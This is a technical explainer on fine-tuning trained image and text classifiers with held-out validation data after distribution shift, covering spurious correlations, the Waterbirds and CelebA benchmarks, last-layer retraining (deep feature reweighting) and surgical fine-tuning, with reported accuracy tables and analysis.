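# Fine-tuning a trained classifier on held-out validation data after distribution shift

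## The problem and what the methods share

Fine-tuning after distribution shift means adjusting a trained classifier with a small number of labelled examples closer to the data it now has to handle. Distribution shift is the difference between the source data, which supplied the original training examples, and the target data, which the classifier must label now. There may be only a few hundred new examples. They often come from a validation set, which is labelled data held out from the original training and ordinarily used only to compare models. A modern network has millions of parameters and can easily memorise a few hundred labels, so the adjusted classifier may fit them perfectly but perform no better, or even worse, on the rest of the target data.

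### A classifier that relies on the background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, an image dataset that has become the usual test case. Each image shows a bird cut from an existing photograph and pasted onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier that used only the background would get about 95% of them right.

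Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, starting from a version that already had general training on photographs. It averaged 97.3% on test images when they weighted the four combinations of bird and background as in the training data. On the worst of the four it managed 60.0%, not far above a coin toss. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the size of each combination:

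| Bird and background | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the same four training counts but name the groups in reverse order, so 3,498 would be the number of waterbirds on water and 56 the number of landbirds on water. The 95% rule can't show which order is right, because 184 and 56 are each about 5% of their class either way. But the paper that introduced the dataset, by Sagawa and colleagues, states that the smallest group is the 56 images of waterbirds on land, so the reversed list looks like a slip. The difference matters mainly to someone deciding which images are scarce enough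 to be worth collecting.

In Waterbirds, the image background is a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds, with two labels and two backgrounds, has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups. If the classifier's accuracy on group g is a(g), and the target contains the groups in proportions q(g), then accuracy on the target is the sum of q(g) · a(g), which is never below the smallest a(g). Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for every mixture of the known groups. The bound does not cover groups that nobody defined, or changes within a group, such as the same birds photographed through fog.

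Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training examples. It goes wrong partly because a small group, such as the 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images in the experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, contributes little to that average. But the network in that experiment still reached 100% training accuracy on every group, including those 56 images, without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones. Everything that follows is affected by the fact that the model no longer makes mistakes on the training set by the end of training, so finding its mistakes requires examples it has not fitted.

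The 60.0% figure depends on the details of training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data, with random cropping and flipping of the images, and measured 74.9%. When they raised the weight decay tenfold, the result fell to 24.1%, while average accuracy stayed at 94.4%. A gain over standard training is therefore meaningful only when measured against the standard model from the same paper.

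### Kinds of shift and the benchmark datasets

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts shifts by what changes between source and target. In some shifts, only the inputs change, as when the source is a set of clean photographs and the target is the same kind of photographs with noise or blur. In others, the mix of subpopulations changes, as when both datasets have a class called "vegetables" but contain different vegetables. In a third kind, the labels change, or the relationship between labels and features does. The paper's artificial example of this kind takes ten numbered classes and renames each label y as 9 − y, without changing the pictures.

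Waterbirds could go under either of the last two headings. Source and target contain the same four groups in different proportions, which sounds like a change in subpopulations. Lee and colleagues instead classify it as a change in how the labels relate to the features, because birds and backgrounds look the same as before and the classifier needs to combine them differently. Their classification is more useful for choosing a method because it reflects a judgement about which part of the classifier to repair.

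Five more datasets recur in the experiments.

- **CelebA** has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label, gender as the spurious feature and only 1,387 blond men.
- **MultiNLI** has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither; words such as "never" and "nothing" go with contradiction, and the smallest group is the 1,521 entailments that contain one.
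- **CivilComments** consists of online comments, toxic or neutral, in which mentions of a demographic identity correlate with toxicity.
- **Camelyon17** contains medical images from several hospitals, which differ in how they collect and process them.
- **FMoW** contains satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, with differences in date and region between source and target.

With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group for CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% for MultiNLI. Comparing results on CivilComments takes some care because Kirichenko and colleagues score it over 16 overlapping groups, one for each pair of label and identity, while Hill and colleagues merge the identities and use four groups. Lee and colleagues treat Camelyon17 as close to an input shift, because lighting differs between hospitals, and FMoW as close to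 a subpopulation shift.

A held-out set may not be a sample of the target distribution. The Waterbirds validation and test sets show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so the validation set is much better balanced than the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in ordinary use a validation set would be a random sample of the skewed training data. CelebA is closer to that case, where blond men make up 182 of the 19,867 faces in the validation set, about the same proportion as in training. Making a perfectly balanced subset requires cutting every group down to the size of the smallest one, which leaves 728 faces from CelebA and 532 birds from Waterbirds.

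### Comparing models and changing them

An engineer can use held-out labels either to choose between models or to train one. Choosing means training several models without those labels, scoring each on the held-out set and keeping the best. If the engineer instead includes the labels in the loss, each one affects the model's weights. Sagawa and colleagues used the labels only for choosing, selecting the penalty strength and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

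Kirichenko and colleagues argue that using group labels only to pick among models wastes them, because the same labels should also help to find a better model. Nearly every method in this literature needs data with group labels to choose its hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), including methods promoted as training without such labels. For example, Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, finds the difficult training examples without group labels, but its users still need a validation set that has them.

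The argument about cost seems right, but the gain in accuracy varies. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, fits a new final layer to the held-out examples. It reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 86.7% for Just Train Twice, and 88.3% against 81.1% on CelebA. On CivilComments the difference was under one point. Correct-n-Contrast, which also uses validation group labels only for tuning, scored 88.8% on CelebA, level with deep feature reweighting given the spread between runs. The Waterbirds comparison also favors any method that trains on the validation set, because tuning alone cannot exploit that set's balance to the same degree.

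Labels used to update the weights can no longer provide an unbiased estimate of the model's performance, and even labels used only to choose among settings make the chosen one look somewhat better than it is. The usual solution is to divide the held-out set into a fitting part, used to update the weights, and a selection part, used only to compare settings and decide when to stop. A separate test set of labelled target examples is then used once, after every choice has been made. Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in half this way to choose the strength of their penalty, then refit on both halves with the chosen value. The refit uses more labels to update the weights, but leaves only the test set for evaluating the final model.

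### One objective for all the methods

The methods look less alike than they are. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the original model and let S be the subset of them that may change. Everything outside S stays at its old value. Fine-tuning on n held-out examples then means reducing

Σᵢ wᵢ · loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

over the parameters in S, where the sum runs over the n examples, wᵢ is the weight of example i, and λ sets the price of moving away from the original model. Training starts at θ₀ and takes T steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way by η times that gradient, η being the learning rate.

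Each method is a choice of S, w, data, penalty, T and η:

| Method | S | w | Data | Penalty | T and η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, as Lee and colleagues run it | Every layer | Equal | Small target set | None in the objective | Early stopping; best of three learning rates |
| Surgical fine-tuning (Lee and colleagues) | One block of layers | Equal | Small target set | None in the objective | The same |
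| Deep feature reweighting (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Final layer, started afresh | Equal | Validation data, cut to equal groups | Absolute size of the new weights | A logistic-regression solver, with no learning rate to tune |
| Class-balanced retraining, upweighted form (Hill and colleagues) | Final layer, started afresh | Higher for the rarer class | Held-out data with the original skew | None | As many epochs as the original training; η = 0.01 |

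Other methods make wᵢ larger when the original model gave the example's correct label a low probability. Deep feature reweighting fits the formula except for the penalty. It discards the old final layer, so the penalty measures the new layer's distance from zero rather than from the old layer.

The settings can partly substitute for one another. With plain gradient steps and no penalty, the parameters can move at most η · T · G from θ₀, where G is the length of the longest gradient during training. Halving either the learning rate η or the number of steps T halves this bound if G stays the same. A small η or early stopping therefore limits the distance even when λ is zero, and comparing two methods that differ in S is of little use if one of them also ran with a badly chosen η.

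Fixed weights cannot always achieve the lowest possible worst-group loss, and whether they can depends on S. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the trained parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), then, under mild technical conditions, some set of weights exists for which the worst-group solution also minimises the weighted loss. The usual logistic loss is convex when only a linear final layer is trained, but not when the whole network is. They also construct a non-convex case with two examples in which a worst loss of 0.6 is attainable but minimising any weighted sum gives 1.0. Even in the convex case, finding the right weights requires solving the worst-group problem, so practitioners use rules of thumb. The most common is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency. When Sagawa and colleagues applied this idea to the original training of whole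 networks, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and fell from 66.4% to 64.8% on MultiNLI.

### Why start from the old model, and why use labels

Training on the target examples alone worked less well than also using the source data in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues. When they trained every layer from scratch on the balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds, worse than guessing, and 77.8% on CelebA. They also fitted a final layer to the features of a network trained only on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and got 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. The same procedure with features from the source-trained model gave 92.9% and 88.3%. Source training therefore added about four points on Waterbirds, where the ImageNet features already supplied most of what the task needs, and about fifteen on CelebA.

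Adaptation without labels instead keeps the old model and adjusts it to unlabelled target inputs, typically by making its predictions more confident. Lee and colleagues tested one such method, MEMO, which makes several altered copies of an image and updates the network so that its average prediction across them is more confident. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.4% when they let only the first layer change and carried the updates over from image to image. On corrupted ImageNet images, carrying updates over in the same way but letting every layer change lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%. Confidence is a poor substitute for a label because a network can become more confident in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. The problem would be worse on Waterbirds, where a classifier that treats a lake in the background as proof of a waterbird may already be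 confident when it is wrong, and only a label would reveal the error.

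## Retraining only the last layer

The convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 act as a feature extractor, turning an image into 2,048 numbers called features. A final linear layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each class. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the feature extractor from standard training unchanged and fits a new final layer to held-out examples in which every group is equally common. In a two-class problem, this means fitting 2,049 numbers (2,048 weights and an intercept) instead of millions.

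### The procedure

1. Train the whole network on the source data with standard training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Run the held-out examples through the trained network once and save the features that reach the final layer.
3. Standardise each feature: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, computing both on the data that will fit the new layer.
4. Draw a group-balanced subset by keeping every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
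5. Fit a logistic regression to this subset with an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of the weights.
6. Choose the strength of the penalty by fitting on one half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half.
7. Keep that strength, go back to the full validation set, fit the layer ten times on ten different random balanced subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

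The fit in step 5 minimises

Σᵢ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, b) + (1/C) · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where w holds the new weights, b is the intercept and C is the inverse of the penalty strength. Kirichenko and colleagues try seven values of C: 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. The price of a unit of weight therefore runs from 1 to 100. It is the only hyperparameter they tune for DFR.

An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. It adds 1/C to the training objective per unit of weight, however small the weight is, so a feature stays out of the classifier unless it reduces the loss faster than that. The slope of a squared penalty shrinks to zero as the weight does, so almost every feature keeps a small weight. Dropping features is useful on Waterbirds, where the balanced subset has 532 images and each image has 2,048 features. With more features than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling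 perfectly, including a random one, so retraining only the last layer can still overfit a held-out set of this size.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the balanced subset can be very small when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong. Refitting the last layer on new random subsets makes use of some of the discarded data.

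Retraining the last layer takes little compute. Once the features are saved to disk, the images are no longer needed, and Kirichenko and colleagues could refit the layer on features from 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor.

### Why a new final layer can be enough

DFR can work only if the network has already learned to recognise the birds and merely relies too much on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The same model scored 73.8% on its worst group with ordinary test images and 93.7% with grey backgrounds. A network trained on grey-background birds from the start did only slightly better, at 95.5%.

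They also removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary images but was still 94.0% on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to tell the birds apart even though the background alone was enough to classify every training image correctly.

Both results may hold because the network's score for an ordinary Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In a hypothetical example, a duck adds 2 to the waterbird score and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the model outputs "landbird" even though it detected the duck correctly. Shrinking the weights on the background features would correct the output without the model learning anything new about ducks.

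The networks are also not simply biased toward backgrounds. When the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds with no bird.

These networks had all started from ImageNet weights, so the ability to recognise birds might have come from there. In their decoding experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this by training a small network, ResNet-20, from random weights on images called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn and spurious. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to learn. It shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. After training, they fitted a logistic regression to the network's features, using balanced held-out data, to see how well the bottom half could be predicted from them.

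When the top half agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the decoded accuracy almost matched that of a network trained with the top half blacked out. When the top half always agreed, the original classifier scored 0% on its worst group. Decoding still gave high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

The decoded accuracy at 100% is weaker evidence than it looks that the network learned the harder feature, because features learned for one pair of shapes can help with another pair. The paper includes a control for this, a network trained only on the 0s and 1s, with its last layer refitted to the bottom halves. The control reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. The network that had seen both halves did clearly better only on the digits, with an accuracy of 99%. Its high decoded accuracy on the clothes could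 therefore come entirely from general-purpose shape features. At 95% and 99%, the decoded accuracy beat the control on all three datasets, which is better evidence that the network had learned the harder feature.

Another experiment varied the strength of the correlation more finely. It used coloured handwritten digits in five classes, with one colour usually accompanying each class in training:

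| Share of training images with the usual colour | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Standard training on data without the correlation gave 94.5%. DFR recovers nearly all of that performance up to a 95% correlation. It falls about fourteen points short at 99.5%, where exceptions are so rare that learning the digits well would do little to reduce the training loss.

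In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether training the whole network for robustness produces better features than standard training. Their main comparison was with group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues), which minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for the entire training set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with standard training. After DFR replaced the last layer of both models, it was 90% with group DRO and 91.1% with standard training. No robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of the six datasets once both models had a new last layer. DFR also failed to improve the best group DRO models on most of the datasets, which is consistent with group DRO mainly learning a good last layer.

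### Results on the four benchmarks

The table gives the test accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report, with group DRO for comparison. The mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so it measures accuracy on data distributed like the source data.

| Dataset | Worst group: standard | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Mean: standard | Mean: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
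| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR comes close to group DRO on three datasets without using group labels on the training data. It trails by three points on MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues note that equal groups are not the best mixture there, which may be part of the reason. Spread Spurious Attribute, a 2022 method, is a fairer competitor in one respect, because it also trains on the group-labelled validation set. It uses that set to guess the training set's missing group labels. It scores higher than DFR on CelebA (89.8%) and MultiNLI (76.6%), lower on Waterbirds (89.0%) and about the same on CivilComments (69.9%). DFR's main advantage over this method is that it is simpler.

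Mean accuracy falls on all four datasets. On Waterbirds it drops from 98.1% to 94.2%, so the error rate on source-like data roughly triples, from 1.9% to 5.8%. A classifier that ignores the background will inevitably lose some accuracy on this data, because 95% of the birds appear in their usual surroundings and the background helps predict the label. If the target data is expected to have the same mixture as the source, it is better to keep the old layer, unless errors on the rare group are especially serious.

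DFR's loss of mean accuracy on CelebA is between four and six points, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The main results give a mean accuracy of 91.3%, but an ablation table in the appendix gives 89.6% for what appears to be the same model, with the same worst-group accuracy of 88.3%.

### Which steps matter

Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for the full procedure. Retraining the last layer without the penalty still improved on standard training by 13 points on Waterbirds and 39 on CelebA, so most of the gain comes from refitting on balanced held-out data.

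Averaging several fits also helps, and more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a single fit gave 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%, after which the improvement levelled off. Averaging probably helps more on CelebA because its random subsets vary more. Every Waterbirds subset contains all 266 waterbirds in the validation set and 266 of its 933 landbirds. Every CelebA subset contains the same 182 blond men, but the other 546 faces come from a pool of nearly 20,000, so one draw can easily be unrepresentative.

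Another way to balance the groups is to keep all the examples and draw from the small groups more often. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the validation data and got 89.2% on Waterbirds but only 67.7% on CelebA. If one pass makes as many draws as there are faces, each blond man appears about 27 times, while most faces from the largest groups do not appear at all, so the layer can memorise the blond men. The version with repeated draws also used a different solver and ran for ten epochs, so the lower score may not be due to the repeated draws alone. However, DFR without its penalty scored 86.0% on CelebA, so a missing penalty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of twenty points.

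The source of the balanced examples matters as well. Group labels on the training set would make it possible to refit the last layer on training images and save the validation set for other purposes. Kirichenko and colleagues compared this with the standard procedure, and then with a version that hid the minority groups from the feature extractor and used them only to fit the last layer:

| Balanced data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
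|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training data that the extractor had already fitted | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training data, with minority groups hidden from the extractor | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Retraining the last layer on validation data worked better than retraining it on reused training data on every dataset, by twelve points on CivilComments. This is because the network had already classified its own training images perfectly. Its features for a memorised image of a waterbird on land differ from its features for a new one, so the last layer learns from one distribution and is then applied to another. Plots of the Waterbirds features show this difference for reused training images but not for validation images.

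Hiding the minority groups makes the original classifier much worse, with worst-group scores of 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments. Yet last layers trained on these models' features did better than last layers trained on features from models that had seen the minority examples, except on Waterbirds, where the two were about equal. When minority examples are this rare, saving them for the last layer can help more than using them to train the feature extractor. On CelebA, the result was even better than with validation data, though the training set also has more blond men (1,387, compared with 182 in the validation set).

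The settings for the original training matter less. The model with tenfold weight decay, which scored 24.1% on its worst group, rose to 88.0% after DFR. Across eight configurations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after DFR ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that stopping the original training early made little difference once they refitted the last layer, even for methods whose worst-group accuracy before refitting collapsed late in training.

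After step 3, the standardised features all have the same variance but remain correlated, which *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes as a problem. If a hundred features respond partly to the background, they rise and fall together, and a classifier can exploit the background by giving each a small weight. With a squared penalty on the weights, the penalty for using a direction in feature space is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the variance of the data along that direction. The penalty for a direction with a variance of 100 is thus a hundredth of that for a direction with a variance of 1. Whitening rotates and rescales the features so that the penalty is the same for all directions.

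In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 90% of which followed the spurious correlation, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. Holstege and colleagues also report that whitening can improve DFR. Their argument applies less directly to DFR on Waterbirds for two reasons. Their analysis concerns squared penalties, whereas DFR uses an absolute one. Also, 532 examples are too few to estimate the correlations among 2,048 features accurately, so whitening depends on a corrected estimate of the variances. Without that correction, it would inflate directions that contain mostly noise.

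### When the features are missing or weak

Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the features do not contain. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network on Waterbirds from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% after standard training and only 53.9% after DFR. On CelebA, DFR raised it from 39.8% to 85.0%. Waterbirds has far fewer training images than CelebA, apparently too few for the network to learn what birds look like.

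Much of the success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took a ConvNeXt Large network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and fitted only the last layer. They got 94% accuracy on the worst group this way, and 94.3% when they also trained the feature extractor on Waterbirds. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features.

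Their results also suggest that starting from a better network can remedy weak features. Across 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly in line with the original model's mean accuracy. The best ConvNeXt models reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after DFR, each about four points above the ResNet-50 result in the benchmark table.

Source training can also damage useful features. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network whose inputs contain a core feature, which determines the label up to some noise, and a spurious feature, which is a noisy copy of the label in the source and pure noise in the target. Let c be the variance of the noise in the core relationship and s the variance of the noise in the spurious one. The predictor with the lowest loss on the source gives the core feature a share

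α = s / (c + s)

of the total weight and the spurious feature the rest. If c is 1 and s is 4, the core feature gets 80%. If the two values change places, it gets 20%.

Suppose the network has only one feature, a mixture of core and spurious in these proportions. In the target, a new last layer has to multiply the mixture by 1/α to bring the core part back to full size, and this multiplies the spurious part too. The noise from the spurious input is therefore multiplied by (1 − α)/α in the prediction. This factor equals c/s, which is 0.25 in the favourable case and 4 in the other. Ye and colleagues prove that when c is smaller than s, retraining the last layer after long enough source training brings the target error to at most 1 + c/s times the lowest possible. With c = 1 and s = 4, the error is at most 25% above that minimum. When c is larger than s, they prove that the error stays above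 the minimum, and the gap can be large.

They then added noise to Dominoes images and labels and trained a network from ImageNet weights. When the core feature was noisier than the spurious one, a last layer retrained on the network's features did worse than one trained on the original ImageNet features. Waterbirds is a favourable case, with no noise in the bird labels and 5% in the backgrounds. A dataset such as CivilComments may be less favourable, since people disagree about what is toxic but seldom about whether a comment mentions a religion. Ye and colleagues propose finding some of the features without labels and freezing them before supervised training, so that training on the labels cannot remove them.

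Sometimes an earlier layer contains information that the last layer lacks. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks can discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to a selection of features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The selection is necessary because using more layers adds candidate features but no held-out examples.

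### When the shift concerns something else

DFR makes a classifier rely less on features that don't help predict the label in the held-out data. If these data break the link between label and background, the new layer relies less on backgrounds, which helps little when the target data differ in some other way. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and refitted its last layer on images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Changing the background of a test image then left the prediction unchanged 92.4% of the time, up from 87.5% for a layer fitted to ordinary images. They also tested on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, which differ from photographs mainly in how the objects themselves look. Accuracy there rose only slightly, and only when they used all 45,000 training images.

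Held-out data that target the appearance of objects improved accuracy on ImageNet-R more. Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs so that surface texture no longer indicates the class. Refitting the last layer on a mixture of repainted and ordinary images raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 23.8% to 27.2%, nearly matching the 27.6% from training the whole network on the same mixture. On images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, the same refit raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7%, while whole-network training reached 45.7%. The network had apparently already learned most of the features needed to classify the renditions in ImageNet-R, but not those needed for corrupted images, and refitting the last layer could not add them.

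Chest X-rays are a different sort of exception. In the dataset that Izmailov and colleagues used, most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so the drain predicts the diagnosis. DFR seldom improved models trained on this dataset. They think this is probably because the original last layer had already weighted the features correctly.

### What the comparisons with larger updates tested

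Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained more than the last layer on the balanced validation data. Retraining the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds, the same as retraining the last layer alone in that experiment, and 87.2% on CelebA, about a point lower. Retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%. Retraining all layers gave 35.6% and 77.8%, the same figures as in the from-scratch experiment described earlier.

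Each of these runs reset the layers it retrained to random values, discarding their trained weights. Resetting all layers leaves nothing of the source model, and 532 images are far too few to train a ResNet-50 from scratch. The drop to 35.6% therefore measures the effect of discarding the old weights. The runs don't show whether accuracy also falls when more layers are fine-tuned gently from their trained weights.

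The paper's other full-network baseline started from ImageNet weights and updated every layer on the balanced validation set for ten epochs, without the source training data. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR, which had the advantage of a feature extractor already trained on the source images. A fairer comparison is with a last layer fitted to plain ImageNet features, which used the same starting weights and held-out data and reached 88.7% and 73.1%. Updating the whole network was about level with this on Waterbirds and eleven points better on CelebA, where the ImageNet features were weakest. Neither baseline starts from the source-trained network and updates all its layers with a small learning rate, so these results don't show whether careful fine-tuning would have matched or beaten DFR.

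## Updating other layers, the whole network or only the outputs

On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a source-trained network on 400 balanced images, choosing the learning rate on held-out data. This gave 88.0%, so updating the whole network can work when it starts from its trained weights. Updating only the last layer did slightly better, at 89.9%. For other kinds of shift, updating layers other than the last worked best.

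### Surgical fine-tuning

Surgical fine-tuning limits S, the set of parameters that may change, to a block of adjacent layers. Tuning every layer (full fine-tuning) and tuning only the last layer are special cases. In 2022, it was unusual to update the layers near the input and freeze the later ones, because the standard advice was to do the opposite.

Lee and colleagues tested nine shifts, though they give the number as seven tasks in the abstract. For each shift, they tuned each block of layers separately and compared the results with tuning the whole network. The ResNets have three or four blocks of convolutional layers and a last layer. For Camelyon17 and FMoW, they used CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on a broad range of captioned images. The target sets ranged from 62 images for FMoW, one per class, to 5,000 for corrupted ImageNet, five per class. Living-17 and Entity-30,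 which test new subpopulations of animals and objects, had 50 images per class.

The table shows seven of the nine shifts, with results averaged over three runs:

| Target data | Best part to tune | No tuning | Every layer | Best single part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Corrupted ImageNet | First block | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | A middle block | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
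| Entity-30, new subpopulations | A middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with renamed labels | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The paper calls all of these average accuracies, but the Waterbirds and CelebA figures are probably worst-group accuracies. Otherwise the untuned classifiers would do much worse than guessing on balanced two-class data.

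The best single part beat full tuning every time, but not always by a meaningful margin. The difference was 0.4 points on Living-17, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.7, and 1.9 points on Waterbirds, with standard errors of 1.2 for both. The gains on corrupted CIFAR-10, renamed labels and CelebA are more convincing. On corrupted CIFAR-10, tuning the first block helped even with one image per class, and its lead over full tuning shrank as the number of images grew, as one would expect if freezing mainly prevents overfitting.

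The advantage of tuning a middle block on Living-17 also appeared with a different architecture, CLIP ViT-B/16. Tuning the third of four transformer blocks gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for tuning the whole network and 72.6% for tuning only the last layer.

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a principle from causal modelling: the process that generates the data consists of separate mechanisms, and a shift usually changes only one of them. Blur changes how a scene becomes pixels but not what makes a frog a frog. It does not follow that a trained network keeps these mechanisms in separate layers, so they also created shifts whose location they knew. They added random noise to the weights of one block of a CIFAR-10 network and tried to repair the damage by tuning each block in turn:

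| Tuned part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Every layer | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Tuning the wrong block could give very poor results, while tuning the whole network was 4.7 points below the best result when the noise was in the first block and less than one point below it in the other three cases. An engineer who is unsure where the shift lies therefore risks more by guessing a single block than by tuning them all, at least when there are enough labels. This experiment tuned on the CIFAR-10 test set, which is much larger than most held-out sets.

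### What each layer can undo

A network with two layers is enough to show why the location matters. Lee and colleagues write its output as

f(x) = vᵀ φ(Bx)

where the matrix B is the first layer, φ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the vector v is the last layer. Suppose the network fits the source perfectly.

In the first scenario, the labels stay the same but each input x becomes Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ solves the problem exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, so the last layer receives the same features as before. Changing only the last layer, v, may not help at all. For example, inputs might have two coordinates, with the label depending only on the first, so that B passes on only the first. If A swaps the coordinates, the features of a target input no longer contain the number that determines its label, and no choice of v can recover it. Brightness changes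 and Gaussian blur are invertible in this simplified model, but pixelation is not, so even changing the first layer cannot fully undo it.

Suppose the inputs stay the same but every label y becomes ty. Multiplying v by t accounts for this change exactly. When t is positive, multiplying B by t works equally well, because φ(tz) = tφ(z). But when t is negative and all the entries of v are positive, updating only the first layer cannot produce the negative labels, because the output is never below zero, whatever B is.

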